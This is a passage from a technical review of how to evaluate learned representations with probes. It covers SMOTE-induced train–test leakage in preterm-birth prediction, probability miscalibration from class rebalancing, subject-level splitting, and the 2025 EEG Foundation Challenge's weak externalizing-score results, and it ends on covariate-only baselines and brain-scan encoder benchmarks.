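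Their probe was a single linear layer on top of the frozen encoder. They kept all of each person's scans on the same side of the split and tested on a fixed tenth of the data. The probe distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUC of 0.895. It predicted age with a mean absolute error of 4.16 years and a root mean squared error of 5.23 years.

Lozupone and colleagues do not report the error from guessing the mean age, but they give the spread of ages in each diagnostic group. Combined, the groups have a standard deviation of about 7.4 years, almost the same as in Geenjaar and colleagues' sample. The newer encoder's MAE is therefore about 30% below that of guessing the mean, and its $R^2$ is about 0.50, compared with 32% and 0.53 for the VAE on fMRI. The newer encoder's image-reading component started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection,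 which may account for part of its score. Probing the encoder before training it on brain scans would have measured that part.

Lozupone and colleagues also report results for the same encoder trained with diagnostic labels. Its MAE on age was worse than the autoencoder's, at 4.34 years, but its root mean squared error was better, at 4.63 years. One of these two numbers is probably wrong. For normally distributed errors, the root mean squared error is about 1.25 times the MAE, as it is for the autoencoder, but here the ratio is only 1.07. That would require nearly all the errors to be about the same size, with hardly any predictions close to the true age.

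Huynh and colleagues do list the error from guessing the mean, which makes it possible to spot mistakes of this kind. For the mental-speed test, they report that guessing the mean has an $R^2$ of −2.274 and a root mean squared error of 11.96 points. Their best model has an $R^2$ of 0.111 and an error of 11.28 points, which implies that an error of 11.96 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0, so the −2.274 must be a mistake. With the correct value, the best model is only slightly better than guessing the mean, with a mean absolute error of 8.92 points against 9.65.

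*BrainG3N* (2026), which describes a masked autoencoder for structural scans, also includes a check on the competing model, an earlier encoder called BrainIAC. A linear probe on the frozen BrainG3N encoder predicted age with a mean absolute error of 4.43 years over five folds that kept each person's scans together. With the same probing code, BrainIAC's error was 7.33 years, close to the 7.51 its developers had published, so a faulty pipeline is unlikely to explain its worse result.

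## Preterm birth prediction: class rebalancing and leakage between training and test data

Leakage inflates an encoder's own score, sometimes from chance to nearly perfect, whereas a faulty baseline only makes the encoder look better by comparison. The best-documented case is the prediction of preterm birth, meaning birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy. Between 2013 and 2020, eleven studies reported predicting it from electrical recordings of the uterus, most of them with near-perfect scores. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, rebuilt all eleven. They could get close to the published scores only by rebalancing the classes before splitting the data into training and test sets. When they split the data first, the predictions were little better than guessing.

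### The recordings and the synthetic patients

The studies used a public dataset of 300 pregnancies with one recording each. Four electrodes on the woman's abdomen recorded her uterine activity for about half an hour, around either week 23 or week 31. 262 of the women delivered at term and 38 preterm, so always predicting "term" is 87% accurate.

All eleven studies trained ordinary classifiers on hand-designed features, such as the signal's median frequency or its irregularity, rather than on learned representations. The same mistake can happen with learned embeddings, because it can occur whenever each person is represented by a list of numbers.

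Ten of the studies dealt with the shortage of preterm cases by generating artificial ones, using either SMOTE (the synthetic minority oversampling technique, introduced in 2002) or a close relative called ADASYN. SMOTE takes a real minority case $x_i$, finds its nearest neighbours within the minority class (usually five), picks one of them, $x_j$, and places a new case at a random point on the line between the two:

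$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda(x_j-x_i),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

The new case gets the minority label. Raising 38 preterm cases to 262 takes 224 synthetic ones, or about six for each real one.

### Why the order matters

The researcher should split the data first and run SMOTE on the training part alone. Suppose the researcher instead runs SMOTE on all 300 records and then divides the enlarged set of 524 into ten folds. A real preterm record in the test fold is a parent of about twelve synthetic records on average, and about eleven of those will be in the training folds, labelled "preterm". Some are nearly copies, since a fifth of all synthetic records lie within a tenth of the way from one parent to the other. Synthetic records also make up about 85% of the test fold's preterm cases, and most of them have both parents in the training data. SMOTE makes no synthetic records from term records,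 so a classifier can do very well by checking whether a record resembles the preterm records in its training data.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) measured this contamination in a popular dataset about customers leaving a phone company. When SMOTE ran before the split, 36.6% of the synthetic training points had at least one parent in the test fold. About 36% would be expected by chance if a fifth of the data were held out, since both parents would be in the training set with probability 0.8², or 64%. In *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a classifier's accuracy rose as the share of test cases available to SMOTE increased.

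The leak can produce a high score even when there is nothing to learn. Vandewiele and colleagues generated 10,000 points, each made of five random numbers, and labelled a tenth of them positive at random. When they applied SMOTE before the split, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.95. The AUC was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.49 without SMOTE.

### The scores before and after correction

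Seven of the eleven preterm studies reported an AUC. The table gives the published values and those from the rebuilt versions.

| Classifier and oversampling method | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling before split | Rebuilt, oversampling after split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 | 0.495 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
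| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 | 0.438 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 | 0.491 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 | 0.508 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 | 0.575 |
| Random forest, ADASYN | 0.888 | 0.917 | 0.519 | 0.484 |

The other four studies reported accuracies of 83% to 97%. The rebuilt versions reached 86% to 99% with the leak and had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.57 without it.

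With only 38 preterm cases, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.05. The best corrected result, 0.624, is therefore only weak evidence of a real signal, because it is the highest of eleven results. Vandewiele and colleagues also tested several thousand features one at a time. The best had an AUC of 0.69, which is probably too high because it is also the highest of many.

Rebuilding a study can't prove what its original code did. Vandewiele and colleagues had to fill in missing details, and they chose whatever gave the best performance. Even these choices did not reproduce the published scores without the leak, so the leak is by far the most likely explanation. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) proposes an easier way to catch such errors, by checking whether the reported scores are arithmetically possible for a test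 on 38 positive and 262 negative records.

The mistake is still common. For *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of the method's first 25 years, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled papers that apply existing resampling methods and read 110 of them in full. Of these, 46 resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, 41 resampled only the training data, and 23 did not specify. Weighting the sample by period, they estimate that 37% of such papers contain the leak (95% interval 26% to 48%).

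### Which probes are most exposed

Freezing the encoder does not prevent the leak, because the leak happens after the encoder has produced its vectors. Nearest-neighbour probes are especially vulnerable, because the leak puts points closely related to the test cases into the training data.

*Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* re-examines a study of about 307,000 survey respondents in which nearest neighbours beat every other classifier. The original analysis applied a version of SMOTE to the whole dataset. When the new analysis applied it only to the training data, all the scores fell and nearest neighbours no longer ranked first. Leakage can therefore change how classifiers rank as well as inflate their scores.

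Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, found a similar difference between classifiers of Reddit posts about mental health. The usual procedure cuts long posts into chunks and duplicates chunks from the rarer classes before splitting the data, so pieces of one post and exact copies of a chunk can end up in both the training and test sets. After they corrected this, the macro-F1 (a score that combines precision and recall within each class, then averages over the classes) of XGBoost, a method built on decision trees, fell from 0.960 to 0.670. Logistic regression fell only from 0.686 to 0.658. The inputs were weighted word counts, not embeddings, but the contrast suggests that a linear probe would often gain less from the leak than a flexible one. A linear probe can still benefit, because it can also memorise its training data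 when weakly penalised.

Class weights avoid this leak because they create no new records, so nothing derived from a test case can enter the training set.

### What rebalancing does to the probabilities

Done correctly, rebalancing mostly raises the probabilities that a probe gives to the rare class. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of people in the population who are cases. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with representation $x$ is a case are

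$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{case})}{P(x\mid\text{not a case})}$$

Training on equal numbers of cases and non-cases replaces the first factor with 1 and leaves the second unchanged. To recover the right probability, the researcher has to put the first factor back. With $\text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, this gives the prior correction:

$$\text{logit}(p)=\text{logit}(p_{\text{balanced}})+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

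At a prevalence of 10% the added term is −2.2. A balanced probability of 50% becomes 10%, and one of 80% becomes 31%.

The correction is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change their ranking or the AUC. A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced probabilities is equivalent to a threshold of $\pi$ on the corrected ones. A researcher who wants the probe to find more of the rare cases can therefore train on the original data and lower the threshold.

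Real probes follow this only approximately, because they are fitted to limited data. SMOTE also changes the second factor, because the synthetic points it creates on lines between real cases don't have the same distribution as real cases.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all this with logistic regression. They predicted from age and two ultrasound measurements whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. The training set had 2,695 women, 19% of them with a malignant tumour, and the test set had 674. They trained on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, by duplicating cases and by SMOTE.

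Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got an AUC between 0.79 and 0.80 with every method they used. The predicted probabilities were about right on average without rebalancing and far too high with it. Correcting the average after rebalancing would have meant subtracting between 1.32 and 1.50 from the logits, depending on the method. The prior correction for a prevalence of 19% subtracts 1.44, so it accounts for nearly all of the error.

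Rebalancing did improve the detection of cancers at the standard threshold of 0.5. Without it, the model recognised about 30% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. Rebalancing brought both figures to around 70–80%, but so did lowering the threshold on the original data to 0.192, the proportion of malignant tumours in the training set.

The inflated probabilities could harm patients. A clinic might refer women for specialist surgery when their risk of cancer exceeds 30%. This threshold implies that missing a cancer is a little over twice as bad as an unnecessary referral. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that, by this standard, using the rebalanced models would have been worse than referring nobody, because the clinic would have referred too many women with benign tumours.

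In simulations with a prevalence of 1%, 10% or 30%, rebalancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it by discarding data. Adding a constant to the logits corrected the average predicted probability, but the probabilities were still too spread out, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. This problem was worst with SMOTE.

The evidence on AUC is less uniform for other classifiers. In the preterm study, correctly applied oversampling raised the AUC of all eleven rebuilt methods, by 0.02 to 0.11. But all eleven used the same 38 preterm births, so a chance pattern in those cases could have helped them all. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling over many datasets and classifiers. SMOTE had the higher AUC in 49.7% of the comparisons. It had the higher geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of cases recognised) and specificity (the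 share of non-cases recognised) in 83.5%, but that measure, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold.

### Rebalanced test sets

Rebalancing the test data is a separate mistake, and it can make a probe look far more useful than it is. Take a probe with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. On a test set of 500 cases and 500 non-cases, it flags 400 cases and 100 non-cases, so 80% of its positive calls are right. If only 100 of 1,000 people are cases, as in the earlier example of such a probe, the share falls to about 31%. In general the share is

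$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

The prevalence of preterm birth ranges from 5% to 18% across countries. The same probe's positive predictions would be correct 17% of the time at 5% prevalence and 47% of the time at 18%.

Discarding non-cases from the test data at random doesn't bias sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy or AUC, though it makes them less precise. Adding synthetic cases can bias all four, because the probe is then scored partly on artificial data. Intharah and colleagues found scores computed on resampled test data in 46 of the 110 papers they read.

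### Rebalancing to compare representations

Bad probabilities matter less when the aim is to compare how much information two encoders hold about a rare condition, because nobody will use the probe to make medical decisions. Rebalancing can also prevent an uninformative tie. Suppose both probes train on 100 patients and 900 healthy people, and neither gives anyone more than a 50% chance of being a patient. At the standard threshold, both have a balanced accuracy of 50%, even if one ranks patients much better than the other. This outcome is realistic, since the median sensitivity without rebalancing was zero in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with a prevalence of 1%.

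Class weights move both probes to a threshold where balanced accuracy can show the difference between the encoders. AUC can show it without rebalancing, so reporting both helps check that a gap does not come from the threshold. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) compared ways of training encoders on medical images, some with very uneven classes. It scored them by the balanced accuracy of linear probes on the frozen encoders, averaged over five training runs.

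Rebalancing the classes when training the probe, but not the encoder, is usually enough. Intharah and colleagues describe research on image collections with many rare classes, in which networks learned features at least as well from the natural class proportions as from balanced data, and only the final classifier benefited from balancing.

### Many recordings from one person

Splitting the data before rebalancing still allows leakage if the same person is in both the training and test sets, because a probe can then score well by identifying the person. This happens easily when researchers cut a long recording into short windows and assign the windows to folds at random.

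*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people. One healthy person always walks at 1 metre per second and the other at 0.4. The other two people have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, and a classifier tested on a new person would be right about half the time. But if each person contributes ten measurements and these are split randomly between training and test data, the classifier can learn from the training data that whoever walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and it scores 100%.

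They then measured the effect on real data from 30 people who carried a phone while walking, sitting, climbing stairs and so on. The classifier had to identify the activity from 2.56 seconds of motion. With random splits, its error was about 2% even when the data came from only two people. When it was tested on people who weren't in the training data, its error was 27% with data from two people and about 7% with data from thirty.

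The danger is probably greater for covariates such as age, sex or diagnosis. A person's sex or diagnosis is the same in every window, so recognising someone from the training data is enough to predict it. In the phone study, everyone did all six activities, so recognising the person did not by itself reveal the activity.

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors. Twenty-eight of them (45%) split the data randomly, and their median error was 5.6%, compared with 13% in the papers that kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set. The papers covered different problems, so the split may not explain the whole gap.

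Two of the paper's reviewers replied in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little argued that never putting the same person's data in both the training and test sets can make a classifier look worse than it is. If each person's data form a distinct cluster, leaving a person out removes part of the pattern the classifier needs, and the training and test data no longer have the same distribution. Little thought the real problem was confounding between identity and diagnosis, which no way of splitting the data removes. For example, if all the healthy participants were younger than the patients, a classifier could do well on new people from the same study by detecting their age.

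Varoquaux answered that the split should depend on the intended use. A classifier meant to diagnose new patients needs to be tested on new people, while one meant to follow a known patient may learn from that patient's earlier recordings and should be tested on later ones. Saeb's team agreed that separating people is not sufficient, but pointed out that with random splits one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose.

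Little's point about age is right, and it applies to every probe score in a study with unmatched groups. The objection about distributions is weaker when the probe is meant for new people, because they will differ from the training participants just as the test participants do. In Saeb and colleagues' simulations, splits that kept each person's data entirely in either the training or the test set gave an error close to that on ten newly generated people, while random splits greatly underestimated that error. Little also suggests running both kinds of split, since a large gap between their results is a sign that the classifier is recognising individuals.

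### Encoders that have already seen the test participants

A probe can also have an unfair advantage if the encoder's training data included the test participants. How serious this is depends mainly on whether that training used their labels.

*NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) documents both situations in an audit of EEG encoders. One encoder, LaBraM, had trained without labels on a public dataset that includes ten people who later served as test participants. It had most likely seen their signals, but it could not have learned which responses belonged to which class. Another encoder had trained on a collection of epilepsy recordings with the seizure labels included. Its training data contained 20 of the 24 case folders in the test, and those 20 held 87% of the test examples with seizures, so a high score on those recordings may be partly due to memorization.

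Training the encoder on test participants' signals without their labels is usually a mild leak. The encoder may represent those people somewhat more accurately than new ones, but it can't learn the covariate directly, and the probe still trains on other people. The main risk is in comparing encoders, because one trained on the test participants may score slightly higher than one that wasn't for that reason alone. Running SMOTE before the split or dividing one person's windows between training and test is a serious leak even if the encoder was trained without labels, because the probe then trains on a near-copy of the test person's data together with that person's label.

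The surest protection against leakage is to assign people to groups before any training begins. Thapa, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *SleepFM*, using overnight sleep recordings cut into 30-second clips, with more than 900 clips per person. They trained the encoder on 11,261 people, trained logistic regression probes for age group and sex on another 1,265, tuned settings on 141 and tested on 1,401. The test set contains 1.3 million clips, but clips from one person are not independent, so the uncertainty of the scores depends much more on the number of people than on the number of clips.

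Researchers who probe somebody else's encoder can't choose its training data. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), which compares 23 EEG and time-series models, marks every score where a model's training data overlapped with the test dataset. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), five of the six models had trained on recordings from the large hospital collection used for some of the test tasks, so the evaluation also included tasks from other sources.

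## Predicting a psychiatric symptom score from EEG: the 2025 competition

The EEG Foundation Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, guarded against leakage by testing models on people whose recordings the organisers had never published. In one of its two tasks, teams had to predict a psychiatric symptom score for children and young people from their EEG. The contest drew 1,183 teams and more than 8,000 submissions. The winning model on this task explained about 4% of the variance in the score.

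### The recordings and the externalizing score

The data came from the Healthy Brain Network, a study of psychiatric and learning disorders in young people. *EEG Foundation Challenge* (Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3,000 participants aged 5 to 21 did six tasks while 128 electrodes recorded their EEG. Three tasks were passive, such as resting or watching short films, and the other three required responses, such as pressing a button to show which of two flickering patterns had the stronger contrast.

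Parents filled in the Child Behavior Checklist, a questionnaire about problem behaviour, and a bifactor model turned their answers into four scores. A bifactor model assumes that each answer depends on a general tendency to have problems of any kind, called the p-factor, and on one narrower tendency. For child $i$ and question $j$,

$$\text{answer}_{ij}=a_j\,p_i+b_j\,s_i+\text{error}_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the child's p-factor, $s_i$ is the child's score on the narrower factor that the question belongs to, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are fitted weights. The narrower factors here are internalizing (problems directed inwards, such as anxiety), externalizing (problems directed outwards, such as aggression) and attention. The model keeps all four factors uncorrelated. A child with many problems of every kind can therefore have an average externalizing score, because the p-factor accounts for what the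 problems share.

Aristimunha and colleagues planned to have teams predict all four scores, but Meta's *Psychopathology prediction* describes the final task as covering only externalizing.

The Healthy Brain Network publishes its EEG data in batches called releases, and no participant appears in more than one. Of the eleven public releases, teams could train on ten and check their models on Release 5. The final test used Release 12, which was still unpublished. Teams submitted code for the organisers to run, so they never had the test recordings.

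### From normalised error to variance explained

The contest ranked models by normalised root mean squared error. The scoring code in the EEG Foundation Challenge's *Rules* confirms that the divisor is the standard deviation of the true scores in the test set:

$$\text{nRMSE}=\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{std}(y)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad R^2=1-\text{nRMSE}^2$$

A model that predicts the test set's mean for everybody has an error of exactly 1. The EEG Foundation Challenge's *Leaderboard* lists 0.97843, 0.98519 and 0.98817 as the three best errors on externalizing, so the winner's typical error was only 2% smaller than that of guessing the mean. The three errors correspond to explaining 4.3%, 2.9% and 2.4% of the variance. BrainLM's symptom scores couldn't be converted this way because the variance of its targets was unknown.

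The contest's other task was to predict how quickly participants responded in the contrast test. The best error was 0.88668, which corresponds to explaining 21% of the variance. Yang reports in *Scaling EEG foundation models on VSC* that the winning team used a masked autoencoder trained on over 8 million stretches of EEG. Response time is probably an easier target because the response usually happens during the two seconds of EEG that the model receives. An externalizing score summarises a parent's view of a child's behaviour over months, and any trace of it in a few seconds of EEG is likely to be faint.

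### The best of thousands of submissions

Luck matters when the margin is this small and the test set has few people. Release 12 probably contains a few hundred, judging by earlier releases. Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) found in *NeuralBench* that the first eleven releases include 2,820 people with usable recordings and an externalizing score, an average of 256 per release. Release 11 has 292 people in the response-time task, according to *Behavioral Latency as Weak Event-Time Supervision for EEG Reaction-Time Decoding* (2026).

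Suppose the test set has 250 people, and a model's predictions are unrelated to externalizing. Their correlation with the true scores will still vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 0.063. Among 1,000 independent models like this, the highest correlation would be about 0.20. If that model's predictions also happened to vary by the right amount, it would explain 4.2% of the variance and score 0.979, almost the same as the real winner's score.

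Luck had less room to affect the real contest than this imaginary one. The 8,000 real submissions were spread over two tasks, and many were probably variants of the same model, so there were far fewer independent attempts. The organisers also planned to limit daily submissions in the final phase, to stop teams from tuning their models to the test set. About 13 of the 1,000 useless models in the imaginary contest could get below 0.99, but only three real teams did.

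Even so, the winner's 4.3% probably overstates how well the model would do on new people, because a model that happens to suit the test participants is more likely to finish first. The order of the top three is also uncertain. Their shares of variance correspond to correlations of about 0.21, 0.17 and 0.15, and the gap between first and third is about one standard error of a single correlation, although comparing models on the same people is somewhat more precise than that suggests. Testing the winning model, unchanged, on another unpublished release would remove the effect of selection.

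The organisers also mistakenly left the test samples in order, and some teams exploited this. Neighbouring samples usually came from the same person, so a team could combine its predictions for them. Contestants who asked whether this was allowed got contradictory answers. The order didn't reveal anyone's externalizing score, and the original plan to predict one score per person would have let everyone combine samples. But the teams that combined samples had more EEG per prediction than the others.

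Predictions can improve a lot when each one uses more EEG. Segal, Svechinsky and Fekete (2026), in *STST-JEPA*, tested an EEG encoder on NeuralBench's version of the externalizing task, which uses Release 5 as the test set. The correlation between predicted and true scores rose from 0.141 with 2 seconds of EEG to 0.215 with 30 seconds, which raised the share of variance explained from 2.0% to 4.6%. The difference between the contest's first and third places is smaller than this improvement, so it could come from how the teams combined samples.

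Segal and colleagues' result is also some evidence that the weak signal is real, since they used a different model and different participants. Their encoder may have had a slight advantage, because its training data included Healthy Brain Network recordings, possibly from some of the test participants, though without their externalizing scores.

### A good representation can have a low score

The same encoder predicted other covariates well. On NeuralBench, with its last layers fine-tuned, it predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.911 and age with a correlation of 0.749. On Segal and colleagues' own validation data, a probe on the frozen encoder predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.891 and age with a mean absolute error of 3.06 years. Guessing the mean age gives an error of about 10 years. The encoder therefore cannot have lost most of the information in the EEG.

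Other models show the same pattern. Banville and colleagues compared 14 network architectures on 36 EEG tasks and found that age and sex prediction were close to saturation, while the models did much worse on several other tasks, including predicting externalizing. When every encoder does badly on one covariate, the most likely reasons are that the EEG contains little information about it or that the labels are noisy.

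Noisy labels limit the correlation that even a perfect representation can reach. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people, as opposed to random error. If a measurement $x$ has reliability $\rho_x$ and a measurement $y$ has reliability $\rho_y$, the correlation between them is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

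Random errors in $x$ and $y$ that are unrelated to each other and to the true values don't change the covariance, but they increase both standard deviations. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so the errors pull it toward zero. This is called attenuation.

For example, suppose the externalizing score has a reliability of 0.8 and whatever the model measures in the EEG has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation could not exceed $\sqrt{0.8\times0.7}$, or about 0.75, even if the two underlying traits were identical. The model could explain at most 56% of the variance, and the lowest possible error in the contest would be 0.66 instead of 0.

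These reliabilities are only illustrative. *A Granularity-Aware EEG Feature Framework for Psychopathology Dimension Prediction* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four questionnaire scores and calls the reliability of such scores moderate, but gives no figure. Even the reliability of the whole questionnaire would not tell us how reliable the narrower scores are, because a bifactor model removes much of their real variance and leaves the error. Suppose that random error makes up 10% of the variance in a simple total of the externalizing questions, and that the p-factor accounts for 60%. Removing the p-factor leaves 40% of the original variance, and a quarter of that is error, so the reliability falls from 0.90 to about 0.75.

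The contest's scores were probably low mainly because externalizing is only weakly related to this kind of EEG, at least in ways that current models can detect. Measurement noise does not explain most of the low scores. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the winner's correlation of 0.21 implies a true correlation of 0.28, which still accounts for less than 8% of the variance. Both reliabilities would have to be about 0.35 for noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.21.

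Reliability also doesn't account for a rater's consistent bias. A parent who consistently judges a child harshly produces a reliable score, but the harshness comes from the parent and may leave no trace in the child's brain activity.

### Keeping only the highest and lowest scorers

Cheng and colleagues predicted the same four scores for the participants in Releases 1 to 11, using 3,524 hand-designed EEG features instead of a learned representation. They turned each score into two classes, the top 30% and the bottom 30% of scorers, and dropped the rest. They trained five kinds of classifier on EEG from four conditions: resting with eyes closed, resting with eyes open, watching a film, and looking at flashing disks.

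Dropping the middle makes the classes easier to tell apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average scores of the top and bottom halves of the sample differ by 1.60 standard deviations. The averages of the top and bottom 30% differ by 2.32. A predictor with a small correlation $r$ with the score separates two such groups with

$$\text{AUC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\,r}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

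where $d$ is the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With a correlation of 0.2, the AUC is 0.59 for the two halves and 0.63 for the extreme groups. The predictor is the same in both cases, but the second test leaves out the children who are hardest to classify. Measures for continuous scores rise too. In the extreme groups, this predictor would explain about 6% of the variance instead of 4%.

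Inverting the formula gives a rough estimate of how much variance Cheng and colleagues' classifiers would explain among all participants. The AUCs below are for the best classifier in each of the four conditions.

| Score | Best AUC, lowest to highest condition | Implied variance explained among all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Internalizing | 0.623–0.663 | about 4–6% |
| Externalizing | 0.602–0.640 | about 2–5% |
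| Attention | 0.553–0.576 | about 1% |
| p-factor | 0.527–0.549 | under 1% |

For externalizing, an AUC of 0.64 is about as good a result as an error of 0.978. The AUCs may be slightly high, because each is the best of five classifiers. Cheng and colleagues raised the average AUC over all scores and conditions from 0.590 to 0.608 with their own method of selecting features.

Comparing extreme groups is a reasonable way to find out whether any relation exists, because it makes a weak one easier to detect. The resulting accuracy doesn't apply to a clinic, which can't leave out the children in the middle and doesn't know in advance who they are. Cheng and colleagues say their results don't justify diagnosing individuals, but they suggest that an EEG score could help identify the 30% of children at highest predicted risk, who would then get a follow-up assessment. To evaluate that use, they would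 need to test the classifier on all the children, including the middle 40%.

### Does the representation add to what is already known?

A representation can beat the trivial predictor without being useful if it predicts the target only through facts already on record. A covariate-only baseline predicts the target from those facts alone, without the scan, recording or text. Researchers can then test whether the representation predicts better than the covariates, and whether adding it to the covariates improves the prediction. The second comparison matters more for a clinic that already knows a child's age and sex.

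The externalizing contest needs this baseline because externalizing scores vary with age, as Aristimunha and colleagues note. A model could estimate a child's age from the EEG and then predict the typical score for that age. If it estimated age as well as Segal and colleagues' encoder did, with a correlation of 0.749, and externalizing had a linear correlation of 0.28 with age, this alone would give the winner's correlation of 0.21. If externalizing also differed by sex, and the model could estimate sex too, a weaker correlation with age would be enough.

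The EEG Foundation Challenge's *Starter Kit* listed age, sex and handedness as permitted inputs alongside the EEG, and the organisers promised baselines built on demographic data. The final list of winning scores doesn't include such a baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the 4.3% depended on EEG.

Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, ran both comparisons on text. They used a British study of people born in 1958, who wrote essays at age 11 imagining their lives at 25. The target was whether participants reported probable depressive symptoms at 23, defined as at least 8 of the 24 symptoms on a checklist. Of the 7,226 people with complete data, 6.9% met that threshold.

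The baseline was a logistic regression on six childhood variables: sex, father's social class, parents' psychiatric history, cognitive ability and teachers' ratings of two kinds of problem behaviour. It reached an AUC of 0.737 on 1,446 test participants. The best of seven fine-tuned transformers reached 0.670. A model using weighted word counts reached 0.644, and four larger language models that rated the essays without training on the task reached 0.54 to 0.57. Probes on frozen text embeddings also did worse than the baseline.

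Kua and colleagues tested whether the text added anything by including each model's prediction as a seventh covariate. A text model's predictions for its own training participants are unrealistically good, so a regression fitted on those predictions would rely on them too heavily. To avoid this leakage, Kua and colleagues used five-fold cross-fitting, in which each training participant's prediction came from a text model trained on other people.

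None of the text scores detectably raised the AUC of 0.737. For the fine-tuned transformers, the changes ranged from −0.005 to +0.001, and the 95% intervals exclude gains larger than 0.005. The intervals for the untrained language models include gains of up to 0.014. Kua and colleagues call this test exploratory because they added it after seeing the first test results.

To find out why the text added so little, they also split each transformer's score into the part that a linear regression on the six covariates could reproduce and the remainder. The first part alone had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73, higher than the whole score's 0.64 to 0.67. The remainder had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55. The transformers had apparently picked up traces of the covariates in the essays, but their scores also contained variation that had little to do with later depression. In a separate check, two of the transformers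 could recover the writer's sex and cognitive ability from the text.

The baseline also helps to show whether weak inputs or noisy labels limited the scores. The symptom checklist is surely imperfect, but the covariates predicted the same labels with an AUC of 0.737, so label noise can't be the main reason that the transformers reached an AUC of only 0.67.

The result may be specific to predicting depression twelve years ahead. Kua and colleagues cite a study in which embeddings of essays from the same cohort improved predictions of behaviour problems at age 11 beyond known risk factors. In another cohort, speech recorded at around age 11 predicted internalizing problems up to six years later, beyond human-rated risk factors. The six covariates were also a demanding baseline because they include ability tests and teachers' observations. When only an essay is available, an AUC of 0.67 is still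 better than chance.

Embeddings added more in *Beyond Sensor Data*, a study of wearable devices by Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025). They trained an encoder on data from 162,000 users of Apple devices to summarise each person's week from 27 measures, such as step count, walking speed and resting heart rate. The encoder learned to produce similar embeddings for different weeks from the same person. They chose this method partly because a masked autoencoder had done poorly in early experiments. Across 57 health-related prediction tasks, the encoder outperformed a strong baseline overall. Combining its embeddings with those of an existing encoder for the watch's optical pulse sensor improved predictions on most tasks.

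The gain over the pulse encoder shows that a week of behaviour contains health information that the pulse embeddings lack. Here the existing predictor was another learned representation, whereas Kua and colleagues used a list of known facts. Part of the gain could arise because behaviour predicts a person's age or sex better than the pulse does. Including age and sex in both models before comparing them would rule that out.

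## Brain-scan encoders compared with simple baselines: two benchmarks of 2026

Many studies of brain-scan encoders compare a new encoder only with other encoders, and few include a baseline as strong as Kua and colleagues' six covariates. Two benchmarks published in 2026 are more informative because each tested many encoders and a simple alternative with the same probes. On functional scans, using pretrained encoders did not reliably predict diagnoses better than using a table of correlations. On structural scans, encoders trained on ordinary photographs did better than most of those trained on medical images.

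### Ten fMRI encoders and a table of correlations

Connor Lane and colleagues released BRAINMARKS, an open set of fMRI tests, with *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*. They tested seven encoders from other groups, including BrainLM, and three masked autoencoders of their own, called CortexMAE. They trained CortexMAE on about 2,000 hours of scans from 980 adults aged 22 to 35. One version takes the average signal of each of 400 brain regions as input, another the 3D volume of the cortex, and the third a flat map, which is a 2D image of the cortex's folded surface spread out.

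Six of the tests concern lasting traits: four diagnoses, sex, and age divided into four groups of about equal size. Each dataset has 410 to 826 people, with one five- to seven-minute resting-state recording per person. Lane and colleagues averaged each frozen encoder's output vectors, standardised the result and fitted a logistic regression, choosing the penalty by five-fold cross-validation within the training data. They repeated this for 100 random splits of people into training and test sets and averaged the balanced accuracies.

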